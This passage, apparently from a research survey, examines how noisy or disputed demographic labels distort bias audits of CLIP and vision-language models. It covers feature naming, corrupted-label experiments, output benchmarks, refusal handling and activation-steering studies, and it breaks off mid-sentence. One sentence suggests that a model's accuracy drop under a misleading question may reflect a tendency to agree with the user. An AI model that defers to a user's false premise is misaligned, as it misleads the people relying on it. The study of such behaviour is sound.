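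This is a practical worry in CelebA because some cues correlate strongly with the gender label. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* reports a correlation of −0.789 between the labels "male" and "wearing lipstick", and of −0.667 between "male" and "heavy makeup". *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction* (2018) shows that "male" and "wearing lipstick" each split CelebA almost in half. When two labels are split this evenly, the size of their correlation is nearly equal to the gap in how common one label is between the two groups defined by the other. Lipstick is therefore about 80 percentage points more common among the people labelled as women. A unit that responded only to lipstick would show nearly as large a gap as the perfect gender unit in the example above.

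The correlation doesn't show whether annotators used lipstick to judge gender. Many female celebrities wear lipstick in photographs, so the two labels would be correlated even if they were all correct. The risk of misnaming a unit is the same in either case, but accurate labels give the auditor useful counterexamples. CelebA has well over 10,000 pictures labelled as women without lipstick, and a lipstick unit should be inactive on nearly all of them.

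Concept vectors have the same weakness. *Probing the Probes* (2025) argues that a classifier's accuracy is a misleading measure of whether it has learned the intended concept, because it can score well by using something correlated with the concept. A classifier that detects lipstick instead of gender, for example, can still be accurate. *Probing the Probes* proposes additional measures, including one based on segmentation, which marks where a concept appears in an image. The segmentation measure seems more promising for objects than for people. An annotator can outline a car, but it isn't clear what to outline for "female", and anyone who outlined the hair and lips would be repeating the annotators' assumption.

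### A perfect feature that fails the test

DeBiasLens uses a 90% rule instead of ranking units by their gap. A unit must pass the rule for one group and fail it for every other. This test is more sensitive to label errors than a comparison of averages.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 images labelled "female" show men. A unit that is active on every image of a woman and no image of a man will be active on 850 of them, which is below the cut-off of 900, so it gets no name. If the annotators judged mainly by hair, perhaps 930 of the same images show long hair. A long-hair unit would qualify, provided that fewer than 90% of the images labelled "male" also show long hair, and it could become the audit's "female" unit.

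The rule also treats imprecise units more gently than precise ones. If a unit is active on a share *s* of real members and a share *f* of everyone else, the auditor will find it active on

$$s\,a+f\,(1-a)$$

of the labelled images, and this has to reach 0.9. The highest rate of wrong labels a unit can tolerate is therefore:

| Unit | Active on women | Active on men | Wrong "female" labels it can tolerate |
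|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Good | 95% | 5% | 5.6% |
| Barely related to gender | 95% | 80% | 33% |

The rule keeps the last unit because a mislabelled man will probably activate it anyway. As labels get worse, the rule tends to discard the units that best separate the groups and keep those that hardly separate them.

These numbers are invented, and FairFace's gender labels probably record perceived gender much more accurately than in this example. An and colleagues also offer some evidence that doesn't depend on the 90% rule. They compared the similarity of faces paired by a shared gender, race or age label with that of faces paired at random, and the difference was larger in their autoencoder's units than in CLIP's original embeddings. So the autoencoder had encoded something demographic before anyone named a unit. But the pairs came from labels, so the same result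 would appear if the units had encoded the cues that annotators used.

Testing a unit by switching it off doesn't fully solve this either, because An and colleagues again measured the effect using FairFace's labels. If those labels follow hair length, removing a unit that responds to hair could reduce the measured gender skew and appear to confirm the unit's name.

### Whose features are likely to go missing

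These calculations and the studies of annotator agreement suggest which groups' features an audit is most likely to miss or misname. The conclusions below are inferences from them, not measured results.

Features for perceived gender should be the least affected by random error because annotators usually agree about it, although a shared cue could still mislead them all. Race is harder to label. Besides the confusions already described, the two annotators for *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* had trouble separating Black from Latino people, and Middle Eastern from South Asian people. Even a very accurate unit for "Latino" or "Middle Eastern" would therefore have difficulty reaching 90%.

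The other half of the rule creates a different problem for groups that annotators confuse with each other. Suppose CLIP has a unit that responds to faces that annotators label almost at random as "East Asian" or "Southeast Asian". If the unit is active on more than 90% of both groups, the rule removes it from both. The unit then gets no racial name, even though it responds to people the audit is meant to cover. The same could happen with neighbouring age bands, since people of 38 and 41 don't look very different.

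Even with careful annotators, a large share of a small group's labels can be wrong. FACET has about 43,000 people with a label for gender presentation, and only 95 of them have the label for people outside the binary. If annotators gave that label by mistake to one person in a thousand, about 43 of the 95 labels would be wrong. A feature for that group would then look about half as strong as it was, while the same error rate would make no visible difference to the label for 33,000 male-presenting people.

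When an audit reports a "White" unit but no "Middle Eastern" one, the model may lack a "Middle Eastern" feature, or the labels may have been too inconsistent for the rule to find it.

### Experiments that corrupt the labels on purpose

Researchers have damaged concept labels deliberately, mostly in concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts a list of concepts from an image ("grey back", "orange beak") and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained some on a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. Before training, they flipped each concept label with a fixed probability:

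| Labels flipped | Species predicted correctly | Concepts predicted correctly | Concept alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 96.5% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 91.6% | 71.8% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 58.4% |

The alignment score comes from *Concept Embedding Models* (2022). It groups images by the model's internal representation of a concept and measures how far the images in each group share the same true label for that concept. Of the measures in the table, it comes closest to testing whether a feature's name is accurate. It fell much more than concept prediction accuracy did.

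Although the labels were flipped uniformly, about 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model was right about these concepts only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the others. The average of 85.4% therefore obscures a group of concepts on which the model does worse than a coin toss. Park and colleagues suggest that these concepts may be more ambiguous, and also that rare concepts suffer because flipping adds far more false examples than there are true ones. For a concept present in 100 of 5,000 images, flipping 40% of the labels leaves 60 true examples and adds 1,960 false ones, so only 3% of the positive labels are right. FACET's smallest gender group has the same problem on a smaller scale.

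The ranking of concepts was more robust. For one species, Le Conte's sparrow, the concepts that most influenced the prediction stayed in much the same order when 20% of the labels were wrong, as expected from the formula for random errors. At 40%, the order no longer held, and the model gave weight to irrelevant concepts. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all among those most easily damaged.

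An auditor of CLIP should be careful with these results, because the labels in a concept bottleneck model shape the features during training, so bad labels produce bad features. CLIP's features already exist, and bad labels can only lead the auditor to pick the wrong features or misname them. That is less serious in one respect, because a later auditor with better labels can rename the same model's features. The bird models were harder to correct after training. When Park and colleagues supplied the correct value of every concept to a model trained with 40% of its labels flipped, it identified only 53.1% of the birds, compared with 99.8% for a model trained on clean labels.

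*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did use faces. The researchers flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels for six CelebA attributes, and the accuracy of standard concept bottleneck models dropped significantly. They don't name the six attributes, but they took them from *Concept Embedding Models*, which picked the eight most evenly split attributes in CelebA and used the first six as concepts. "Male" is the sixth most evenly split, according to the ranking in *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction*, and it would also be among the first six if the eight were in alphabetical order. So the experiment very probably corrupted a gender label. But the paper reports only averages over the six concepts, which can conceal a lot, as Park and colleagues' results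 show, so we can't tell what happened to the feature for "male".

Penaloza and colleagues also tested a more realistic pattern of annotator errors on the bird images. The annotators had rated their confidence from 1 to 4, so the researchers flipped 10% of the most confident labels, 20% of the next, and so on up to 40% of the least confident. The standard model's accuracy on species fell only from 75.3% to 73.3%, but its ability to tell images with a concept from images without it fell further, from 0.937 to 0.876 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Someone who checked only the species predictions would hardly notice that the concepts had got worse.

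Neither experiment isolates a demographic label or introduces errors that follow a visible cue, though such errors would be more worrying for an audit. The obvious test with CLIP would be to keep the model fixed, relabel short-haired women in the probe dataset as men, and see which unit is then named "female".

### Do words avoid the problem?

Some audits name features using a word list instead of labelled photographs, so no annotator has to look at a face. But the names then depend on which words are in the list. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from theirs, they got the names "prague" and "lisbon" instead.

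Something similar could easily happen with people. In the same model, a unit that responds to older women could get different names depending on the list. If the list contains "grandmother", the unit may get that name, and an auditor looking for age units might overlook it. If the list contains only "elderly" and "young", the unit is labeled an age unit. If it contains only "woman" and "man", the unit is labeled a gender unit.

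One advantage of naming features with words is that an auditor can claim only that a unit's direction lies close to CLIP's embedding of the word "woman". Opinions about a photograph can't make that claim false, because it is about how CLIP represents a word. The dispute returns if the auditor says that the unit represents women, because CLIP's embedding of the word may reflect much besides gender.

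When the features and the naming tool both come from CLIP, that extra content is hard to detect. Let *g* be the direction in CLIP's space for the appearance of women and *h* the direction for hospital uniforms, at right angles to each other. Suppose CLIP has seen so many captions about female nurses that its embedding of "woman" is a mixture:

$$T(\text{woman})=0.90\,g+0.44\,h$$

A unit that responds only to hospital uniforms points along *h*, so its cosine with "woman" is 0.44. "Woman" may be the closest word on the list unless the list includes "uniform" or "scrubs", one of which would probably be closer. If the unit is named "woman", the auditor might test the name by searching CLIP for that word and checking whether the unit is active on the results. But CLIP ranks pictures by their similarity to the same mixed embedding of "woman", so women in hospital uniforms will come near the top,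 the unit will be active on them, and the test would seem to confirm the wrong name.

People can break this circle by looking at the images that activate a unit. In Rao and colleagues' study, people rated units as more consistent when the unit's direction was closer to its word, and the names tended to be more accurate too. So the similarity score is some guide to which names to trust. But that study covered general concepts such as "sunglasses" and "fog". If people were asked whether a set of faces fit the name "female", they would have to judge by appearance, and the audit would again rely on perceived gender.

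Image generators provide a purer case of naming by words. Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, looked for gender, race and age directions inside models that make pictures from text. They ran pairs of prompts that differed in whether they mentioned an attribute, and used the resulting activations to compute a direction for it. To recognise when a user has already asked for a male doctor, their method measures how strongly the model's activity lines up with the "male" direction and compares this with a threshold:

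$$\text{threshold}=\frac{\text{average for prompts that name the attribute}+\text{average for prompts that don't}}{2}$$

This threshold depends on how the model responds to words, so nobody has to decide whether a face looks male. That is a sensible design for respecting a user's request, but the method still uses the disputed categories. Gaintseva and colleagues define gender as male or female and give each an equal chance when the prompt mentions neither, so the method never deliberately produces anyone else.

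Measuring whether such a method works also requires counting the men and women in the finished pictures. According to Gaintseva and colleagues, researchers commonly use automatic classifiers for this, often based on CLIP, and people check some of the results. These human checks are important because a CLIP-based classifier could share CLIP's assumptions about how a female nurse looks.

### How closely do automatic labels match people's?

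*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* provides unusually detailed evidence on this question. Its researchers labelled about 200 million people in web pictures, too many to label by hand. They had three vision-language models judge the gender of people in a sample of the pictures, with "unclear" and "mixed" among the options. They kept 100,000 pictures, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used most of these to train a classifier that labelled the rest. The procedure for race was similar, but a picture's original caption also had to contain a related word, such as the name of a country.

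The gender classifier matched the three models' shared answer on 97.2% of the pictures held back for testing, and the race classifier did so on 87.4%. These pictures included few of the difficult ones, because most of those had been dropped when the models disagreed about them. The gender classifier scored 95% against people's gender labels for a different set of web pictures.

The more informative test compared the classifier with the two annotators, whose kappa with each other for race was 0.654. The classifier's average kappa with them was 0.638, so by this measure it agreed with the annotators almost as much as they agreed with each other. It also tended to confuse the same groups as they did.

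This supports using automatic labels where human ones are too expensive, but not the idea that they are more objective. A classifier that agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, and has trouble with the same faces, has mostly learned to reproduce human judgements of appearance, including the disputed ones. Using it to name a feature saves money but doesn't settle whether the labels are valid. It may also make the labels look more certain, because one classifier gives the same answer every time and so hides the disagreement that two people would have shown.

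For gender, the classifier disagreed with the human annotators only on pictures they had marked "unclear" or "mixed". The researchers found that in these pictures the classifier sometimes chose a gender from context, especially clothing, even when most of the person was hidden. If an auditor used such labels to name CLIP's features, a unit for dresses could get some undeserved credit as a unit for women, as the hair unit did in the worked example.

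## Do output-only tests avoid disputed labels?

Suppose a tester asks CLIP for pictures of a "CEO" and takes the top 100 results. The tester never looks inside the network, but someone still has to decide which of the 100 people are men. If annotators labelled 80 of them male, Max Skew against an even split is

$$\ln\left(\frac{0.80}{0.50}\right)=0.47$$

Suppose ten of the labels are wrong under the tester's chosen definition of gender. If ten people labelled male are women, the count of men falls to 70 and Max Skew to 0.34. If ten people labelled female are men, the count rises to 90 and Max Skew to 0.59. The results favour men in every case, so the dispute affects the size of the bias but not its direction. It would matter more to a tester ranking two models with scores of 0.47 and 0.55.

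Normalised entropy, which Hamidieh and colleagues used to summarise their searches, has the same weakness. It is 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone belongs to one group. For 80 men and 20 women it is 0.72, but the ten disputed labels could move it anywhere from 0.47 to 0.88. Their target of equal shares also depends on labels, because the equal group sizes in FairFace are counts of annotators' labels.

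As with feature names, labeling errors that depend on a visible cue can exaggerate the result. If CLIP associates "CEO" with short hair, the women who reach the top 100 are the ones annotators were most likely to mistake for men.

### Correct labels, misleading scores

A benchmark can mislead even if every label is right, because pictures of men and pictures of women differ in more than the people they show. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, examined four collections of real photographs. They reduced each picture to one kind of information and trained a classifier to predict the gender label from it. They balanced the numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time.

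| What remained of the picture | COCO-gender | FACET | MIAP | PHASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the objects | 76.3% | 70.6% | 73.3% | 81.3% |
| The background, with the person blacked out | 60.9% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 66.3% |
| Blurred patches of colour | 56.3% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 68.0% |
| Lighting | 51.0% | 49.9% | 51.7% | 60.1% |

MIAP is a set of labels that Schumann, Ricco and colleagues added to Open Images, and PHASE is a set of web images that Garcia and colleagues labelled.

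The researchers then altered the pictures slightly and repeated some standard bias tests. Human viewers still gave the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time, but the bias scores changed. For one version of CLIP, blacking out a tenth of the objects changed Max Skew on FACET by 22%, and lightly blurring the background changed it by 43% on PHASE.

Models that answer in words showed changes of 175% or more, but their starting scores were very small. The score was the percentage of "yes" answers for men minus the percentage for women, over questions about personality, skills and jobs. When a light blur changed LLaVA-OneVision's score on COCO-gender by 166%, the gap in women's favour went from 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points. Because the score averages over 81 questions, opposite differences can cancel out, so a model that says "yes" more often for men on labouring and for women on teaching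 could score near zero.

Hirota and colleagues go too far in concluding that current benchmarks capture responses to objects and backgrounds rather than gender bias. If a photo search ranks women lower because it relies on objects that usually appear with men, the women still end up lower. But the experiment does show that a score from one collection of pictures may not hold for another, even with better labels.

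They recommend publishing each bias score with its sensitivity to such edits, and suggest combining the two as bias × (1 + αΔ), where Δ is the average change and α is a weight. In their example, a gap of 0.05 that changes by 10% is more trustworthy than a gap of 0.03 that changes by 50%. But the model with the 0.05 gap gets the lower combined score only if α is greater than 2, so which model looks fairer depends on the chosen weight.

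### Questions that give away the answer

*debiaSAE* (Sasse, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared five bias datasets and an altered version of one, running the tests with and without the pictures. If a model does as well without the pictures, the test is weak evidence of how it handles images of people.

The pictures mattered in two portrait collections, CelebA and UTKFace. Adding them raised one LLaVA version's score from 46 to 83 out of 100 for detecting blond hair in CelebA, and from 9 to 74 for sorting UTKFace's faces into age groups. The pictures mattered much less in VLStereoSet, which measures how often a model picks a stereotypical caption. Models scored 50 to 60 without any picture, against 33 for random choice, and adding the pictures lowered the score by only 5 to 15 points. In PATA, which pairs flattering captions with offensive ones, adding the pictures left performance unchanged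 or reduced it. A model can probably pick the polite caption without seeing the picture. These models may well have absorbed stereotypes from text, but VLStereoSet and PATA can't show how they respond to a photograph.

VisoGender asks a model to choose the right pronoun for someone pictured at work. Three LLaVA models got at least 96% of the single-person pictures right, which left few errors to compare. Sasse and colleagues therefore wrote a harder version in which the question misdescribes the person's gender, and the largest LLaVA model's accuracy fell from 99% to 80%. But this drop may reflect a tendency to agree with the user rather than gender bias.

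The datasets that passed also depend most directly on disputed labels. The UTKFace test scores a model's answers about a person's gender, race or age group against the labels.

Another problem is the fairness measure, which divides the lowest rate of positive answers for any group by the highest, so a perfect score is 1. Every LLaVA and PaliGemma model scored below 0.1 on heavy makeup in CelebA, but a perfectly accurate model would also score badly because heavy makeup is much more common among the people labelled as women. Some models scored 1.00 without a picture because they gave the same answer for everyone.

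### Changing only the face

Testers can generate both images in a comparison instead of sorting strangers into groups. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. An image model redrew each face ten times, as a man and a woman of each of five races, with instructions to leave the clothes, pose and background alone. When shown two versions of the same photograph, vision-language models tended to pick the man as the person who seemed to earn more and the woman as the person they would feel more comfortable approaching.

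Controlling the rest of the picture changed some results substantially. Chen and colleagues measured how far Gemini 2.5 Pro's salary guesses for each group differed from its overall guesses. For Black people, the gap was 19.4 in an earlier set of uncontrolled photographs and 3.9 in the edited ones. The corresponding gap for education guesses rose from 2.5 to 4.9. The two sets also show different people, so backgrounds may not explain all of the change.

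With this design, no annotator has to decide who is a woman, because each face belongs to the group that the tester requested. But what a "Latino" or "Middle Eastern" face looks like then depends on the image model. The researchers also judged by appearance whether each picture showed the intended race and gender, and found that 97.9% did.

The edits can also alter a person's apparent age, expression or hair, so Chen and colleagues don't claim to have isolated race and gender from every trait that accompanies them. Hirota and colleagues avoided image generators in their experiment partly because these models also reproduce stereotypes. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns in a multiple-choice test with other image editors. This makes it less likely that the results came from the peculiarities of one editor, but all the editors could reproduce the same stereotype.

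### Hiding gender altogether

Marin-Llobet and colleagues made pictures in which nobody can see the worker's gender, so the test has no groups of men and women to compare. The tester instead counts the model's guesses about gender. Depending on the model, 88% to 97% of the guesses for hairdressers were "male", although 92% of American hairdressers are women. No model guessed mostly "female" for a job that mostly men do.

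Nobody had to label a person as a man or a woman for this test, but it still involved some judgement. The human checker could have overlooked a cue that the models picked up, and the question allowed only two answers. The comparison with real hairdressers also relies on a government survey's categories. Because the test contains no visible women, it can't show whether a model treats them worse than men.

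### When the model won't answer

Models decline many questions about people, and a tester's treatment of refusals can decide the result. Suppose a tester shows a model 100 men and 100 women and asks whether each could be a manager:

| | Answered | Refused | Said "yes" | "Yes" among answers | "Yes" among all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 40% |
| Women | 40 | 60 | 20 | 50% | 20% |

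A tester who discards the refusals will find no gap, although the model said "yes" to twice as many men.

Refusal rates differ between groups. In *VISTA* (2026), Qwen2-VL refused for 50.8% of the Asian faces and 35.4% of the Black ones, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused for 64.7% of the Asian faces and 49.1% of the Middle Eastern ones. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of their paired comparisons, mostly because of refusals. They report that discard rates were similar for men and women and varied modestly by race, with larger differences on the question about safety.

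Neutral wording can have the same effect as a refusal. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, count a caption as wrong if it gives the wrong gender, and as correct if it mentions no gender. A model that called everyone "a person" would score perfectly. This scoring makes sense for a test of misgendering, but such a model could still associate nurses with women. Xiang and colleagues also report how often each model mentions gender, which helps a reader distinguish models that name gender correctly from those that avoid mentioning it.

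Three of six models favoured one gender on one set of captions and the other gender on a second set. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because the second set has only 119 pictures of each gender and the gap there is just one extra error for each of the three models.

*FairLens* (2026) measures how often a model refuses to make judgements that the picture can't support, and compares the refusal rates across groups. This would expose the gap in the manager example, but a tester would still need labels to identify which groups' pictures the model had refused.

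### A test that never asks about the person

In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) designed a test that models have no reason to refuse. They first tried 300 prompts from each of four older benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100% of the prompts, and GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97%. These figures count "unsure" as a refusal because that answer can't be used to compare groups, although it is the sensible reply to a question such as "Who is more intelligent?"

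In the new test, the photograph only shows who the user is. The tester attaches a FairFace picture with the words "I've attached my photo" and asks for something unrelated: a story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a term, or the answer to an exam question. The researchers checked five models for refusals and found none. They then looked for differences in the responses to different users. In GPT-4o's stories, for example, mechanics appeared more often for male users and nurses for female users.

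To score the stories, a language model extracts details such as the character's job. For each detail, let *p<sub>g</sub>* be the share of its appearances that come from users in group *g*. With *G* groups, the score is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\sum_g\left|p_g-\tfrac1G\right|}{1-\tfrac1G}$$

If nurses appear in 30 stories for women and 10 for men, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 0.5, or 50 on the paper's 0-to-100 scale. Averaged over all details, the gender score was 14.5 for GPT-5 and 48.0 for InternVL3.5-14B, which had the highest score of the 20 models.

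Comparing these scores with zero would be a mistake. A job that appears in only one story scores 100 whoever the user is, so a model that ignored the photographs would still seem biased unless the testers left out rare jobs. Shuffling the users' labels at random and recalculating the scores would show how much of each score is due to chance.

The story prompt also asks for the character's gender. A model might give the character the user's gender, which Hirota and colleagues accept as harmless, and then pick a job stereotypical of that gender. That would still be a bias, but it would be in the jobs the model gives female characters, and the user's photograph would affect the job only by setting the character's gender.

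The method needs no access to a model's internals, so it works on commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude. It still needs FairFace's labels to sort the users by gender and race. Perceived attributes are the right kind of label because the model, like the annotators, sees only the photograph. But the test misses some of what the older benchmarks were meant to measure. A model that writes similar stories for every user might still misjudge a job applicant from a photograph.

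### Using labels once or twice

An output-only test uses demographic labels once, to form the groups. A concept-based audit may use them twice, first to name a feature and then to form the groups for testing whether removing that feature reduces bias. The CEO search shows how much the second use can exaggerate the benefit of removing a misnamed feature.

Suppose ten of the 80 "men" in the CEO results are short-haired women, so the results contain 30 women rather than the 20 labelled female. An auditor switches off a unit that is named for gender but responds to hair. In the new results, 35 people are labelled female, but five of them are long-haired men, and five short-haired women are still labelled male. The labelled number of women has risen from 20 to 35, while the actual number has risen only from 30 to 35. Max Skew appears to fall from 0.47 to 0.26, but it actually fell from 0.34 to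 0.26.

Not every concept-based audit uses labels twice. Sasse and colleagues chose their internal features by reading descriptions of them, such as one about gender dynamics and equity, and needed labelled pictures only to score the results. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also avoided the first use of labels, by using word lists.

The label critique is therefore a reason to use an output-only test when the claim is only about outputs, such as "this search returns too few women", because naming an internal feature adds another label that could be wrong. But the critique is no reason to trust the groups in an output test more than the same groups in a concept-based audit. Looking inside the model may also still be useful, since a feature with a doubtful name may reveal something that isn't visible in the outputs.

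## What do internal audits find that output tests miss?

The strongest evidence for looking inside a vision-language model comes from Marin-Llobet and colleagues, who tested models on generated pictures of workers whose gender isn't visible. For babysitters and several other occupations, the middle layers leaned towards female words, but the models' answers were still mostly "male".

### Scoring a patch of the picture

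The audit's two word lists, one female and one male, have 21 words each, and the model's own text embeddings supply a vector for each word. Marin-Llobet and colleagues take the visual token for one patch of the picture, at one layer, and project it into the space of the word vectors, using a procedure from *LatentLens* (2026), a method for describing visual tokens in words. They find the *k* words closest to the token and average their labels:

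$$\text{LALS}(t,\ell)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in\mathcal N_k(t,\ell)}g_i$$

Here *t* is the token, ℓ is the layer, and *g<sub>i</sub>* is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. (LALS stands for Latent Association Leaning Score.) With *k* set to 20, a token whose nearest words are 14 female and 6 male scores (14 − 6)/20 = 0.40. Using 10 or 50 neighbours changed the results by less than 15%. The printed lists contain only 42 words, so the full reference set must be longer.

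Many patches show only floor or wall, so the score for a whole picture averages only the 5% of tokens that lean most strongly in either direction. The researchers tested different shares on pictures of visible men and women, and 5% to 7% predicted gender best. Computing the score requires no labelled photographs, but tuning it required someone to label the people in those pictures as men or women.

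### Does the score measure gender?

The score responds to gender when it is visible in the image. In a generated kitchen with nobody in it, the score stayed close to zero, and ten pictures without people averaged +0.001. Adding a man to the kitchen produced a cluster of male-leaning tokens on his body, and adding a woman produced a female-leaning cluster on hers.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also shuffled the "male" and "female" labels on the words, which removed 98% of the signal, so the result depends on which words count as female. But this control can't rule out that pictures of babysitters lie near "mother" only because both involve children, since shuffling the labels would destroy that link as well. A list of only first names would be a better test. The researchers compiled one but don't publish separate scores for it.

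A linear classifier trained on 200 pictures of visible men and women provided another check. It predicted gender with 97% accuracy from an early layer and 94.5% from a middle one. On the ambiguous pictures, its estimates correlated at 0.52 with the word-based score, so each accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other. The reported p-value of 0.003 implies this comparison used only about 30 pictures. Some disagreement makes sense, because the classifier learned from visible faces and bodies, which the ambiguous pictures hide.

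The generated pictures could have had peculiarities that affected the results, so the researchers repeated the test on ten real photographs of construction workers and ten of nurses. In one model, Qwen2-VL, they compared how the score changed across layers for real and generated pictures. The two curves had a correlation of 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses, though the correlation for nurses wasn't statistically significant. In both occupations, the model's internal leaning matches its usual answer, and nobody has yet shown with real photographs that a model can answer "male" when its internal score leans female.

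### Female in the middle, male in the answer

LLaVA was the one model that didn't keep its descriptions neutral, and it described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as male. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues made all four models guess, the answers often differed from the leaning inside:

| Occupation | Women among US workers | "Male" guesses, lowest to highest model | Leaning in the middle layers |
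|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | Male |
| Maid or cleaner | 86% | 98% | Male |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% | Female |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% | Female |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% | Female |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% | Female |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% | Female |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% | Female |

Florists, hairdressers and babysitters are clear examples of the mismatch. These occupations leaned female internally but received mostly "male" guesses. Preschool teachers are a borderline case, because both Qwen models guessed "female" more often than "male", but the other two models' guesses made "male" more common when the researchers pooled all four. No occupation leaned male internally and received mostly "female" guesses.

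In the mismatched occupations, the score rises through the early layers, levels off at +25% to +40% on a normalised scale, and drops sharply near the end, sometimes below zero. Nurses and makeup artists reach higher peaks of +50% to +80%, so they still lean female after the drop. Male leanings persist through the network and often grow. An audit that read only the final layer could therefore miss the female leaning in the mismatched occupations too.

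### What the answers already showed

The forced-choice question reveals the male default without access to the network. The question lists "male" first, which may favour that answer, but the order can't be the whole explanation because every model called most makeup artists female.

The female stereotype also shows up in some outputs. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to reason before guessing, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, and then guessed that the florist was male. Testers can look for such gaps by varying the task. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compares text-only models' answers about the same groups across seven kinds of task. Hirota and colleagues' story test likewise found stereotypes that models didn't state when asked directly. Health workers appeared more often in stories for Black users, and lawyers in stories for White users.

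A model's output probabilities can reveal bias that its answers don't show. Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, asked models which gender does a better job in various occupations and counted answers such as "both" as fair. On one set of questions about gender, LLaVA-NeXT-13B gave a fair answer 77% of the time. But the average distance between the probabilities it assigned to the male and female options and an even split was 0.201, about what an 81–19 split would give. A tester who can see the output probabilities can detect this without reading the inner layers. Lan and colleagues did need the inner layers to find that fairness peaked before the last layer and then dropped.

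Internal scores can reveal differences that forced guesses miss. Most hairdressers and cleaners are women, but the models called nearly all of the workers in both occupations men. A tester who saw only these guesses would probably conclude that the models treat the two occupations the same way. The internal scores differ, however, because pictures of cleaners lean male in the middle layers and pictures of hairdressers lean female. The scores also show which patches of a picture carry the leaning and at which layer it fades. This gives a developer who wants to change the male guesses a better idea of where to start, though it doesn't make those guesses more or less harmful.

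### Pink scrubs and the untuned model

Marin-Llobet and colleagues next changed only the colour of one item of clothing in each picture. A pink hat cut the male leaning for construction workers by about half, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female leaning for nurses compared with blue ones. They point out that people also learn to treat pink as feminine. A pink uniform is weak evidence of the wearer's gender, so at least part of the "female" signal is an association with things that people consider feminine. Testers could run the same experiment without looking inside the model by counting how often its guess changes with the colour.

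To test the common explanation that neutral answers come from developers training models to hide their stereotypes, the researchers compared Qwen2-VL with its base version. The base version hadn't been through instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer acceptably. The female leaning rose and fell in both versions, though the late fall was milder in the base version. In this model, then, pretraining created the pattern and tuning strengthened it. This doesn't fit a simple story in which safety training hides a female stereotype behind a male answer, so an auditor can't assume that a mismatch between a model's internal leaning and its answer comes from safety training.

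The researchers also gave the model occupation names without pictures. For "nurse", "florist" and "librarian", the female leaning grew in the late layers. They conclude that the fall in the late layers is specific to images. This is plausible, but the token for the word "nurse" and the token for a patch of sleeve have different functions in the model, so their scores might differ for other reasons.

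### Changing the activity inside

None of this shows that the female leaning affects the answer. To test that, Marin-Llobet and colleagues subtracted the average vector of the male words from that of the female words and scaled the result to length one, which gave a gender direction *d*. At layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, where the female leaning peaks, they removed this direction from every visual token *h*:

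$$h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

The internal score fell by between 60% and 90% for the female-leaning occupations. The share of "female" guesses fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers and from 50% to 40% for librarians. Each occupation had 20 pictures, so the change for librarians amounts to two pictures. But all the changes were in the expected direction, and the share for firefighters stayed at 0%.

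In the opposite experiment, they added a female direction taken from pictures of visible women and men. They tested it on 30 pictures from each of three of the mismatched occupations. As they increased the direction's strength, Qwen2-VL's "female" guesses rose from about 22% to 100%, and LLaVA's reached about 97%. Adding a random vector of the same size had almost no effect, so the change didn't come from just disturbing the network.

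These results suggest that the middle layers influence the guess, and that the female leaning pushes it towards "female" but is often too weak to determine it. They don't show which part of the network weakens the leaning. Adding the direction in the late layers had no effect, but the vectors there are several times longer, so the same addition is a proportionally much smaller change.

The researchers also note that their word lists are in English and allow only two genders, so a worker whom the model associates with neither gets a score near zero, as does one whom it associates equally with both. They add that every score depends on the LatentLens projection, the only one they have tried. The choice can matter a great deal. In an example from *LatentLens*, that method describes a visual token as "couch", while the older LogitLens returns "potato", presumably because LogitLens predicts the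 next word. A gender score built on LogitLens might therefore change differently from layer to layer. The trained classifier and the two interventions don't use the projection, so the whole finding is less likely to be an artefact of it.

### Encoded and expressed bias in language models

Researchers call a bias *encoded* when they can measure it in a model's internal activity and *expressed* when it appears in the output. Earlier studies often found only weak links between the two, but many used different prompts for each measurement. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) used the same prompts for both in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*. They studied three text-only language models, so their results are indirect evidence about vision-language models.

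Their prompts name a profession but no gender, as in "My friend is a nurse". With six neutral openings and ten continuations of each, every profession gets 60 short texts. A larger language model marks each text as female, male or neutral from explicit words such as pronouns. For a profession *e*, the expressed bias is

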